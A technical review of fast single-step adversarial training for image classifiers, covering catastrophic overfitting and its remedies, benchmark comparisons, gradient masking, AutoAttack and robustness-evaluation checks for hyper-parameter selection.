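Single-step training computes only one attack gradient per image, so it needs about 5 forward passes, compared with 23 for ten-step PGD-AT. Wong and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10, all with a cyclic schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. FGSM with a random start reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs, which took six minutes on one graphics card. Seven-step PGD took 17 minutes, although it needed only 10 epochs.

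The resulting robustness can be genuine. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues calculated the exact share of images that no perturbation of up to 0.1 could make a network misclassify. This share was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Single-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to near zero, while the network still resists the single-step attack used in training.

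### How the network defeats the attack

A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by changing the loss surface so that the gradient at the attack's starting point no longer leads to a harmful perturbation. In the second case the attack does nothing, so the network effectively trains on clean images and its loss stays low.

Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training examples. If the perturbation starts at zero and the budget is 8, a pixel with value 100 appears in training only as 92 or 108, or as 100 where its gradient is zero, so the network may learn to resist only those values. A multi-step attack can also use values in between, such as 104. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations contained more of these intermediate values than when they attacked a robust network.

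*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign of collapse, in which the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. The paper proposes adding a penalty to suppress such images.

### Settings that raise the risk

Wong and colleagues varied the start and step size of the attack at ε = 8/255. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 for 30 epochs, with a peak learning rate of 0.2 and three runs per row, and tested it with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. (The PGD-7 run lasted 40 epochs.)

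| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Zero, with early stopping | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Random, with early stopping | 16/255 | 70.9% | 40.4% |
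| PGD-7, for comparison | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The two collapsed networks have about the same clean accuracy as the best of the other networks. Early stopping preserves some of their robustness, but less than a well-chosen step size gives.

In a finer sweep, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 and fell to zero above 11/255. Because the best step size is so close to the collapse, a search that maximises robust accuracy will move towards the point where training fails. A slightly smaller step lowers that risk and loses little accuracy.

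The type of random start also affects whether training collapses. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, an older method first moved every pixel up or down by 0.15, then took a step of 0.15. Over ten random seeds, its robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs were robust and others had collapsed. Drawing each pixel's initial change uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3, then taking a step of 0.3, averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

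A larger perturbation budget increases the risk of collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 with random-start FGSM at 16/255, and all three runs fell to zero accuracy under PGD-10. In the run they plotted, accuracy collapsed in the 13th epoch. Even a short cyclic schedule that works at 8/255 can fail at 16/255.

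There is less evidence on training length and learning rate. Wong and colleagues state that some schedules and numbers of epochs make collapse more likely. However, they varied the number of epochs to find the shortest run that reaches 45% robust accuracy, not to measure how the risk of collapse changes. They chose the peak learning rate by raising it until the training loss was about to diverge. That test can't detect catastrophic overfitting, because the training loss stays low throughout it. A short trial run without collapse is also weak evidence that a longer run will avoid it, since collapse may occur after the point where the trial ended.

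### Remedies and the settings they add

A random start adds no hyper-parameter, but it makes the step size important. The usual step size is 1.25ε, or 10/255 at the standard budget of ε = 8/255.

Gradient alignment, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), acts on the loss surface. For a random perturbation η, it adds a penalty that pushes up the cosine similarity

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)$$

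A cosine of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at both places, so one gradient represents the whole neighbourhood well. The method adds one hyper-parameter, the weight of the penalty. Training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. The 2020 paper reports that gradient alignment prevented collapse at larger budgets, with results averaged over five seeds and no early stopping. However, training with gradient alignment collapsed in all three runs that Zhao and colleagues report at 16/255. The penalty weight may need retuning for each budget, which would explain the disagreement.

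*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduces N-FGSM, which uses noise larger than the budget and treats it as data augmentation. It attacks the noisy image and does not clip the result back to the budget around the original. Ordinary random-start FGSM does clip, which would undo much of the attack if the noise were that large. For example, if the budget is 8, the noise moves a pixel by +18 and the gradient step is −8, the sum is +10. Clipping returns it to +8, the edge opposite to the direction of the gradient step. The noise range is the setting to tune, and the step size needs adjusting with it.

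Adaptive methods change the step size during training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes ATAS, which sets the step size based on how the loss varies, and FGSM-CKPT, which checks several points along the step and can shorten it. *SORA* mentions a 2025 method that sets each image's step size based on the similarity between the starting noise and the gradient direction. These methods replace a fixed step size with a rule that has its own constants, such as the number of checkpoints.

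### Twenty-one methods under one protocol

These methods come from papers with different networks and schedules, so their published scores are hard to compare. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase, including two versions of multi-step PGD-AT as references. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a variant of it on Tiny ImageNet, with no extra data. Every run used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a batch size of 128 and a one-cycle schedule of 100 epochs. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and repeated each run with three seeds.

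The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the two references and 11 of the 19 fast methods, with the standard deviation over seeds. The times are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 26.9 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 117 |
| NuAT (penalty on score changes across a batch) | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 14.4 ± 3.3 | 10.2 ± 0.4 | 49 |
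| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 26.6 ± 0.1 | 19.9 ± 0.1 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI (starts from earlier perturbations) | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 26.3 ± 0.2 | 19.6 ± 0.1 | 44 |
| FGSM-RS-CS (smooths the change in loss) | 48.6 ± 0.4 | 26.2 ± 0.3 | 18.7 ± 0.1 | 30 |
| Gradient alignment | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 25.4 ± 0.1 | 17.9 ± 0.2 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 24.9 ± 0.5 | 18.8 ± 0.1 | 32 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.3 ± 0.2 | 21.8 ± 0.3 | 13.5 ± 0.1 | 33 |
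| PGD-AT | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 21.4 ± 0.2 | 17.0 ± 0.1 | 116 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 21.4 ± 2.2 | 16.3 ± 0.7 | 32 |
| FGSM-CKPT (listed as SSAT) | 38.3 ± 1.6 | 18.8 ± 0.7 | 11.9 ± 0.1 | 35 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 16.6 ± 0.5 | 14.9 ± 3.8 | 33 |
| ELLE (keeps the loss locally linear) | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 21.2 ± 2.4 | 18.8 ± 0.2 | 49 |

The top three fast methods on CIFAR-10, LIET, FGSM-PGI and NuAT, are too close to rank. On the harder datasets, LIET and FGSM-PGI stay near the top, while NuAT drops to near the bottom. N-FGSM takes as long as random-start FGSM and is almost five points more robust on CIFAR-10, which makes it the better default for someone who wants only a small change to the code.

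Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT, which is true against plain PGD-AT, a weak baseline. They state that every method uses weight averaging, but their table lists PGD-AT with averaging separately, and that version scores six points higher on CIFAR-10. The best fast methods are slightly behind it on both CIFAR datasets and level with it on Tiny ImageNet, and they take less than half the training time.

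The standard deviations suggest that some runs collapsed, which the averages alone don't show. ELLE's result on CIFAR-10, an average of 32.5%, would fit two healthy runs near 47% and one collapsed run near 3%. FGSM-CKPT has 51.5% accuracy under PGD-50 but 38.3% under AutoAttack, a sign of gradient masking.

### A collapse followed batch by batch

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a single-author preprint by Chao Pan, follows the collapse of plain FGSM training in finer detail. It reuses the benchmark's protocol and takes all its baselines from the benchmark's released results without retraining them. Pan is also the benchmark's first author.

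In one run on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan retrained the network, saving its weights every 25 batches, and found that the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Across three seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack had become useless. Weak multi-step attacks also failed. Under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, robust accuracy rose to 86% on a network that PGD-10 could break, so monitoring training with that attack would have missed the collapse.

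The same cosine gave the only consistent warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop. None of the statistics that Pan calculated once per epoch gave a reliable warning. A large gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy doesn't reliably predict the drop, since gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

To see why training does not repair the damage, Pan compared the current weights w with their moving average w̄, whose accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44 to 46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from w̄ to the collapsed w changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss differs so little, gradient descent does little to move the weights back. Pan describes the collapse as a sideways drift of the weights, not a move to a better minimum.

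The measurements support this description for plain FGSM on one dataset. The explanation of why the weight average stays robust is less convincing. Pan argues informally that random drift cancels out in an average, but the average of a random walk also spreads over time, only more slowly. The average may stay robust partly because it lags behind the weights. With a decay of 0.9995, it covers about five epochs, while the drop takes a fifth of an epoch. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing, from 1 to 29 epochs after the weights did.

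### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy resets the weights w to their moving average w̄ when robustness drops. After each epoch, the method attacks 1,000 validation images with PGD-10. If accuracy on these images is more than 8 points below its best so far, the method resets the weights. It does this at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

The reset works only if the average it returns to is robust, so it does not work with every training method. Plain FGSM with resets reached only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, because the average drifted along with the weights. Pan therefore combines resets with a different training loss, which adds two penalties to the classification loss on clean images. Both penalize how much the attack changes the network's class scores, one for each image and the other, adapted from NuAT, for the batch as a whole. A run takes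 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the fastest competitive methods and about two for PGD-AT.

These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10:

| Seed | Without resets | With resets allowed | Resets used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Survived | 50.2% | 0 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 50.4% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 50.6% | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| 3 | Survived | 50.6% | 0 |

The average with resets is 50.5%, 0.35 points above NuAT and level with PGD-AT with weight averaging. Without resets, the two runs that did not collapse averaged 50.7%.

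None of the four guarded runs collapsed, but the resets can explain only one of these survivals. On seed 1, the run without resets collapsed, while the guarded run survived without using any. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse, so this guarded run probably survived by luck. The paper acknowledges that four survivals out of four are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

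A control on seed 2 is better evidence for the mechanism. Resetting the weights at epoch 18 without a detector also saved that run, at 50.0%.

The threshold of 8 points is based on the drops in accuracy observed during healthy training and collapses. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. On one seed, a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by an epoch, after the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%. Lowering the threshold to 5 made no difference, and at 3 the method made unnecessary resets but still scored about 50%. Setting the threshold too low is therefore safer than setting it too high.

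On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the runs reported as final results never triggered a reset, so their scores of 27.2% and 20.5%, slightly above the best fast methods in the benchmark, come from the training loss and its penalty weights. The batch penalty weight that worked best on CIFAR-10 was 4.0, but with it accuracy fell to 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny ImageNet. A weight of 1.25 gave the best result on CIFAR-100. NuAT's poor scores on the same datasets may therefore reflect an untuned penalty more than a fault in the method. Pan retuned the new method for each dataset but not the baselines, which makes gains of about half a point hard to interpret.

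### The comparison with a backdoor

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues likened catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern that activates a response learned from tampered training data. In their account, the FGSM perturbation acts as a weak trigger. The network learns to recognise the class from the perturbation itself, through a separate pathway, and ignores the image when the two conflict.

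Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The collapsed networks were about as accurate on FGSM examples as on clean images, or more accurate. Penalizing perturbation features shared within a class prevented the collapse, which supports the idea that the network was using these features. However, after the collapse, the perturbation directions for different classes overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues reconcile the two findings by assuming that the features the network uses make up only a small part of the perturbation.

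They also borrowed remedies from work on backdoors. After a collapse, one epoch of fine-tuning all the weights on clean images restored stable training, though they warn that the collapse tends to recur. Their more lasting remedy penalises outlier weights. For each convolutional layer, it multiplies a weight's distance from the layer's mean absolute weight by

$$\exp\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+\alpha}-\eta\right)$$

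with η = 10 and a tiny α to avoid division by zero. (Here w̄ with the subscript l is the mean absolute weight in layer l, not a moving average.) At a distance of twice the mean, the factor is about 0.0003, and at twelve times the mean it is about 7, so ordinary weights are almost free to move. All three runs with random-start FGSM stayed stable, at 15.7% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the collapse, so stronger weight decay is not a substitute.

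In both accounts, the failure lies in the weights, and the network keeps good clean accuracy but resists only the attack used in training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the network learning a shortcut that lowers the training loss, while Pan attributes it to the network drifting in a direction that barely changes that loss.

The two papers also differ on where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect a small set of extreme weights, while Pan finds it spread across the network. Restoring the fifth of the weight tensors that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% in the healthy network. A few extreme weights could still be responsible, because they could be scattered over many tensors. The papers also studied different budgets and versions of FGSM. Restoring only the outlier weights in a collapsed network would test the outlier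 explanation more directly.

### A monitoring procedure

The stopping procedure already runs PGD-10 on held-out images after every epoch, and this check can also detect a collapse. FGSM and PGD-3 are unsuitable because a collapse can raise accuracy against them. Wong and colleagues used PGD-5 on a single training batch, which is enough to detect a fall to zero. But with 128 images, the random error is over four points, which is too large to detect a drop of 8 points.

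The check should cover the current weights as well as their moving average. The average is the better candidate for the final network, but it can appear robust for many epochs after the current weights have collapsed.

A drop in robust accuracy to 8 points below its best value so far is a reasonable trigger for saving the current state, repeating the test with more attack steps, and then returning to an earlier checkpoint or a robust average. Ordinary robust overfitting can cause the same drop, but over many epochs. A sudden rise in clean accuracy is a useful second sign of collapse. Pan counts a collapse only when PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

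This check can still miss a collapse. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept 59% validation accuracy under PGD-10, but its test accuracy was 26% under PGD-50 and 8% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes the gap to the model memorising the validation distribution. The validation and test attacks also differed, so gradient masking against the ten-step attack is another possible cause. The selected checkpoint therefore needs a stronger test before use.

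One surviving run is weak evidence that a setting is safe, since half of Pan's runs without resets survived. If a setting collapses in one run out of five, three seeds will all survive about half the time. It takes 14 runs without a collapse to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in five. Few people have the compute for that with every setting, but running three seeds for each finalist and more for the final choice will expose the least stable ones. The results should list each seed's score and the number of collapses, because an average can be far from every individual score, as it was for Pan's four runs without resets, which averaged 29.1%.

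## Choosing the attack that scores each setting

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss harmful perturbations. For a setting s, let R(s) be the true robust accuracy, and let m(s) be the share of images on which a harmful perturbation exists but the attack misses it. The measured score is then

$$A(s) = R(s) + m(s)$$

A rise in m increases A as much as an equal rise in R, so a search that maximises A can favour settings that weaken the attack instead of strengthening the network. This matters because m can differ by many points between settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that scored 57.0% and 57.1% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss. When they added three more attacks, the scores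 fell to 53.4% and 43.5%. The second network had been trained with a substitute for cross-entropy.

The size of m is rarely known, because measuring it requires a proof that no perturbation works. One handwritten-digit network in the same study has such a proof for 93.32% of the test images. The attacks lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so they missed at most 0.64 percentage points.

### Gradient masking and its causes

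Under gradient masking, attacks that follow the gradient fail because it does not point towards nearby adversarial examples. One cause is the scale of the network's class scores. If z_i is the score for class i, p_i the resulting probability and y the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the correct class's score is 10 higher than every other class's. The other probabilities are about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the gradient is small but still usable, because PGD uses only its sign. Multiplying all scores by 20 leaves every prediction the same but raises the gap to 200. The other probabilities fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD cannot change the input.

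Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Their cross-entropy attack reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective against it. Hyper-parameters that change the scale of these scores, as label smoothing can, may therefore change the strength of a cross-entropy attack.

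Other causes are components with no useful derivative, randomness in the network and a rough loss surface. Training alone can make the loss surface rough, as in single-step training, where a weak three-step attack also failed after the collapse.

Gradient masking can also occur in TRADES, which uses a multi-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) trained networks with several random seeds per setting and found runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in which PGD-10 accuracy was much higher than accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Smaller values of β made this overestimate worse. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, lists batch size and learning rate as further factors. People routinely tune all three, so a search scored by PGD-10 could pick a masked run.

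### A training attack that looks better under PGD-10

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced the milder training attack that stops soon after the network makes a mistake. The table gives Pang and colleagues' results for three versions of this attack on ResNet-18. The label 40/100 means that the attack may take one extra step after the network's mistake starting at epoch 40, and two extra steps starting at epoch 100.

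| Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | PGD-10 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ten steps | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 |
| Stopped early, 40/70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% | 6.05 |
| Stopped early, 40/100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% | 7.18 |
| Stopped early, 60/100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% | 6.94 |

The 40/100 version gains 4.0 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD-10, but it loses 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

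The two tests also rank the three milder versions differently. The 40/70 version has the lowest accuracy of the three under PGD-10 and the highest under AutoAttack. It differs from 40/100 by only about 0.6 points on each test, and the results probably come from single runs, so noise could explain the reversal. The wider gap between the two tests is less likely to be noise because all three versions show it. Misleading gradients could cause it, or the ten-step attack may be too weak. The original paper appeared a month before AutoAttack and tested against FGSM, PGD-20 and a margin-based attack.

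The tests also disagree about label smoothing on WRN-34-10, where PGD-10 accuracy was highest at 0.4 and AutoAttack accuracy at 0.2.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein fixed the settings of AutoAttack's four attacks so users don't have to tune them for each network. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

| Part | Method | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
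| APGD-CE | Follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss towards any wrong class | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | Follows the gradient of a scale-free loss towards each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random square patches and keeps those that help; uses no gradients | 5,000 queries |

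APGD is PGD with momentum and a step size that shrinks automatically, so that large early steps explore the allowed perturbations and smaller later ones refine the result. The step size starts at 2ε, which is 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks whether to halve it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. For example, if only 15 of the first 22 steps raised it, the step size drops to 8/255, because the threshold is 16.5. The attack also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

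The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5 for the correct class, then 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all scores by 20 leaves it at −0.5, so large scores cannot make the gradient vanish in the same way.

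In tests on 49 published networks without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 networks. Five of the CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255 or almost the same, show how the parts complement one another:

| Network | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, from Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
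| PGD-AT, from Rice and colleagues | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| The network with very large scores | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| *Bilateral Adversarial Training* | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| A network with a discontinuous output | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* reported 58.6% robust accuracy, twice the figure under AutoAttack. This gap supports the earlier suspicion of gradient masking.

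On ordinary adversarially trained networks, targeted APGD alone is nearly as strong as the full ensemble. It came within 0.3 points of the ensemble on each of the 15 networks that were most robust at 8/255. It is therefore the best choice from the ensemble when there is compute for only one attack.

AutoAttack takes a lot of compute because it must run all four of its attacks on every image that the model keeps classifying correctly. This takes at least 8,800 forward passes per image by Bartoldson and colleagues' operation count, compared with 21 for PGD-10. If the model withstands the attacks on half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, attacking those images takes as much compute as about 38 epochs of PGD-AT. That is practical once or a few times, but not after every epoch of every trial.

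### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. On the network with a discontinuous output, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%, but it fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts. The AutoAttack figure was therefore probably about ten points too high. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

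The standard version of the attack is the wrong test for networks with random components. A modified version for these networks averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB. Under this version, five of the six networks tested at 8/255 were at least 13 points less robust than published.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-picked combination of attacks with one found by automatic search. It notes that RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust networks, lists each defence's best known accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack, because another attack may have found a lower value.

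### The attack's own hyper-parameters

An attack has its own number of steps, step size, number of restarts and loss. If these suit one network better than another, comparing the two networks is unfair. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured and implemented.

Croce and Hein measured the effect of the loss and the step-size rule on 43 networks, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. The best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD left 54.0% and 48.5%. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the measured accuracy by 4.3 to 5.5 points, and replacing the fixed step size with APGD's rule lowered it by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

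More steps do not reliably fix a poor step size. In longer runs, PGD with a fixed step soon stopped improving, usually at a worse loss than APGD reached. The best fixed step also varied between networks. A step of 2ε was usually too large, but it worked best on some networks with gradient masking. On those networks, following the gradient precisely does not help, and large jumps act as a random search.

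*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack over a range of perturbation budgets. A score of 100 means that the attack always matched the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6, untargeted APGD 97.5 and the one-step method 62.9. No attack that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size. The benchmark covers no gradient-free attacks, so it can't replace a check with Square Attack.

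The same attack can perform very differently in different software libraries, so naming only the attack doesn't fully specify the test. APGD scored only 77.5 in the ART library, which uses five restarts by default, while the original code uses one. With a fixed number of passes, the extra restarts leave less compute for finding smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, APGD scored 39.1 in the original code and 97.0 in a library that used DLR instead of cross-entropy by default.

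Coding errors can also hide successful attacks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that PGD in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had fooled the network. Saving the best point found during the search fixes this.

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tunes the attack itself, choosing the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. In a re-evaluation of 12 robust networks, it found smaller perturbations than before. Because the method gives a minimum perturbation for each image, it yields robust accuracy at every perturbation budget instead of only at 8/255.

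An attack, unlike a network, can legitimately be tuned on the images used for scoring, because every adversarial example within the perturbation budget is a real error of the network, however much searching it took. But the tuning effort has to be equal across settings, or the setting whose attack was tuned least will look the most robust.

### Checks for gradient masking

The table combines the checks of Pintor and colleagues with others in common use.

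| Check | Healthy result | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean image | Not zero | Scores are saturated, or a component has no useful derivative |
| Loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Changes by less than 10% on average | Randomness or a rough surface makes single gradients unreliable |
| Best loss over the last ten steps | Changes by less than 1% of its total range | The attack needs more steps or a larger step size |
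| Points along the attack path | No success before a failed final point | The code discards successful attacks |
| Number of steps from 1 to 200 | Accuracy falls, then levels off | If it is still falling, the attack has not converged |
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack gets stuck even where success must be possible |
| Attack without gradients, or from another network | Weaker than the white-box attack | The network's gradients mislead the attack |
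| Cross-entropy replaced by DLR | Accuracy changes by a few points | The cross-entropy gradient is a poor guide |

The unlimited-budget check works because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the image with one from another class. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied it to networks that read ballots. With a budget of 255/255, an iterative attack on the cross-entropy loss still left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy, so the attack had failed to find adversarial images that existed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy at budgets from 2/255 to 64/255 and for 1 to 200 PGD steps.

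*Keep It Real* (2025) gives an example of misleading gradients. It tested a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Accuracy was 78.7% on clean images and 78.8% under white-box PGD, so the attack failed. PGD without access to the defence's gradients lowered accuracy to 48.8%. An attack that replaced the compression step's gradient with that of a smooth substitute network lowered it to 1.0%.

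A network can pass one check and still have its robustness overestimated. On *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, accuracy was 64.2% under Square Attack and 59.1% under the cross-entropy attack. Square Attack was therefore the weaker of the two, as expected when nothing is wrong. Yet the cross-entropy figure was almost 30 points too high, and only changing the loss or switching to FAB would have revealed the problem.

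Pintor and colleagues recommend first checking the gradient and the local variation of the loss on a small sample, because a full attack is pointless if either check fails. After running the attack, they check whether it converged and whether it discarded any successful adversarial examples. If the attack still fails with no obvious fault, the next check is whether it succeeds with an unlimited perturbation budget. They warn that passing every check rules out only known faults, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

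### When an adaptive attack is necessary

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that resisting non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should try to defeat the defence.

For an ordinary network trained with PGD-AT or TRADES, the gradient goes straight through the whole model, so AutoAttack and the checks above are usually enough. An adaptive attack is needed when the setting adds randomness, image processing, a detector or an unusual way of combining outputs. It is also needed when a check fails, or when the training loss targets a feature that the standard attacks depend on.

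"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that uses no adversarial training and looked robust under AutoAttack. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts the highest score in each layer from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers from that class's scores, and uses the third-highest result for each class. The defence's gradients also looked meaningful to people, as those of robust networks often do.

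Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked 100 test images at 8/255, averaging ten runs:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% |
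| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |

All of these techniques already existed, and the largest drop came from removing CrossMax while searching for the perturbations. Those perturbations fooled the original network better than perturbations optimised on it directly, so CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

Two existing checks would have signalled a problem. The first is a plot of the loss surface, which was full of spikes, most of them caused by the randomness. The second, by Zimmermann and colleagues, retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the defence's original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

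An early version of the attack ran in several stages and mistakenly measured each stage's budget from the end of the previous stage, so the total perturbation could greatly exceed 8/255 and the defence looked weaker than it was. The attackers now save the finished images and test them with a separate script. This is good practice for any attack, because a score is an upper bound only if every perturbation stays within the budget.

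### A two-stage procedure

A cheap attack can screen all settings, and a strong attack can then decide between the best ones. Both stages use validation images.

1. Score every trial with PGD-10 at the test budget, using the same images, step size, restarts and loss each time. Save the best checkpoint of each trial.
2. Keep as finalists all settings within three points of the best score that also meet any limit on clean accuracy.
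3. Run AutoAttack on the finalists' checkpoints, with the full set of masking checks on at least the leading one. Use an adaptive attack instead if a setting changes more than the weights.
4. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack in both stages, and choose the setting with the highest resulting accuracy.

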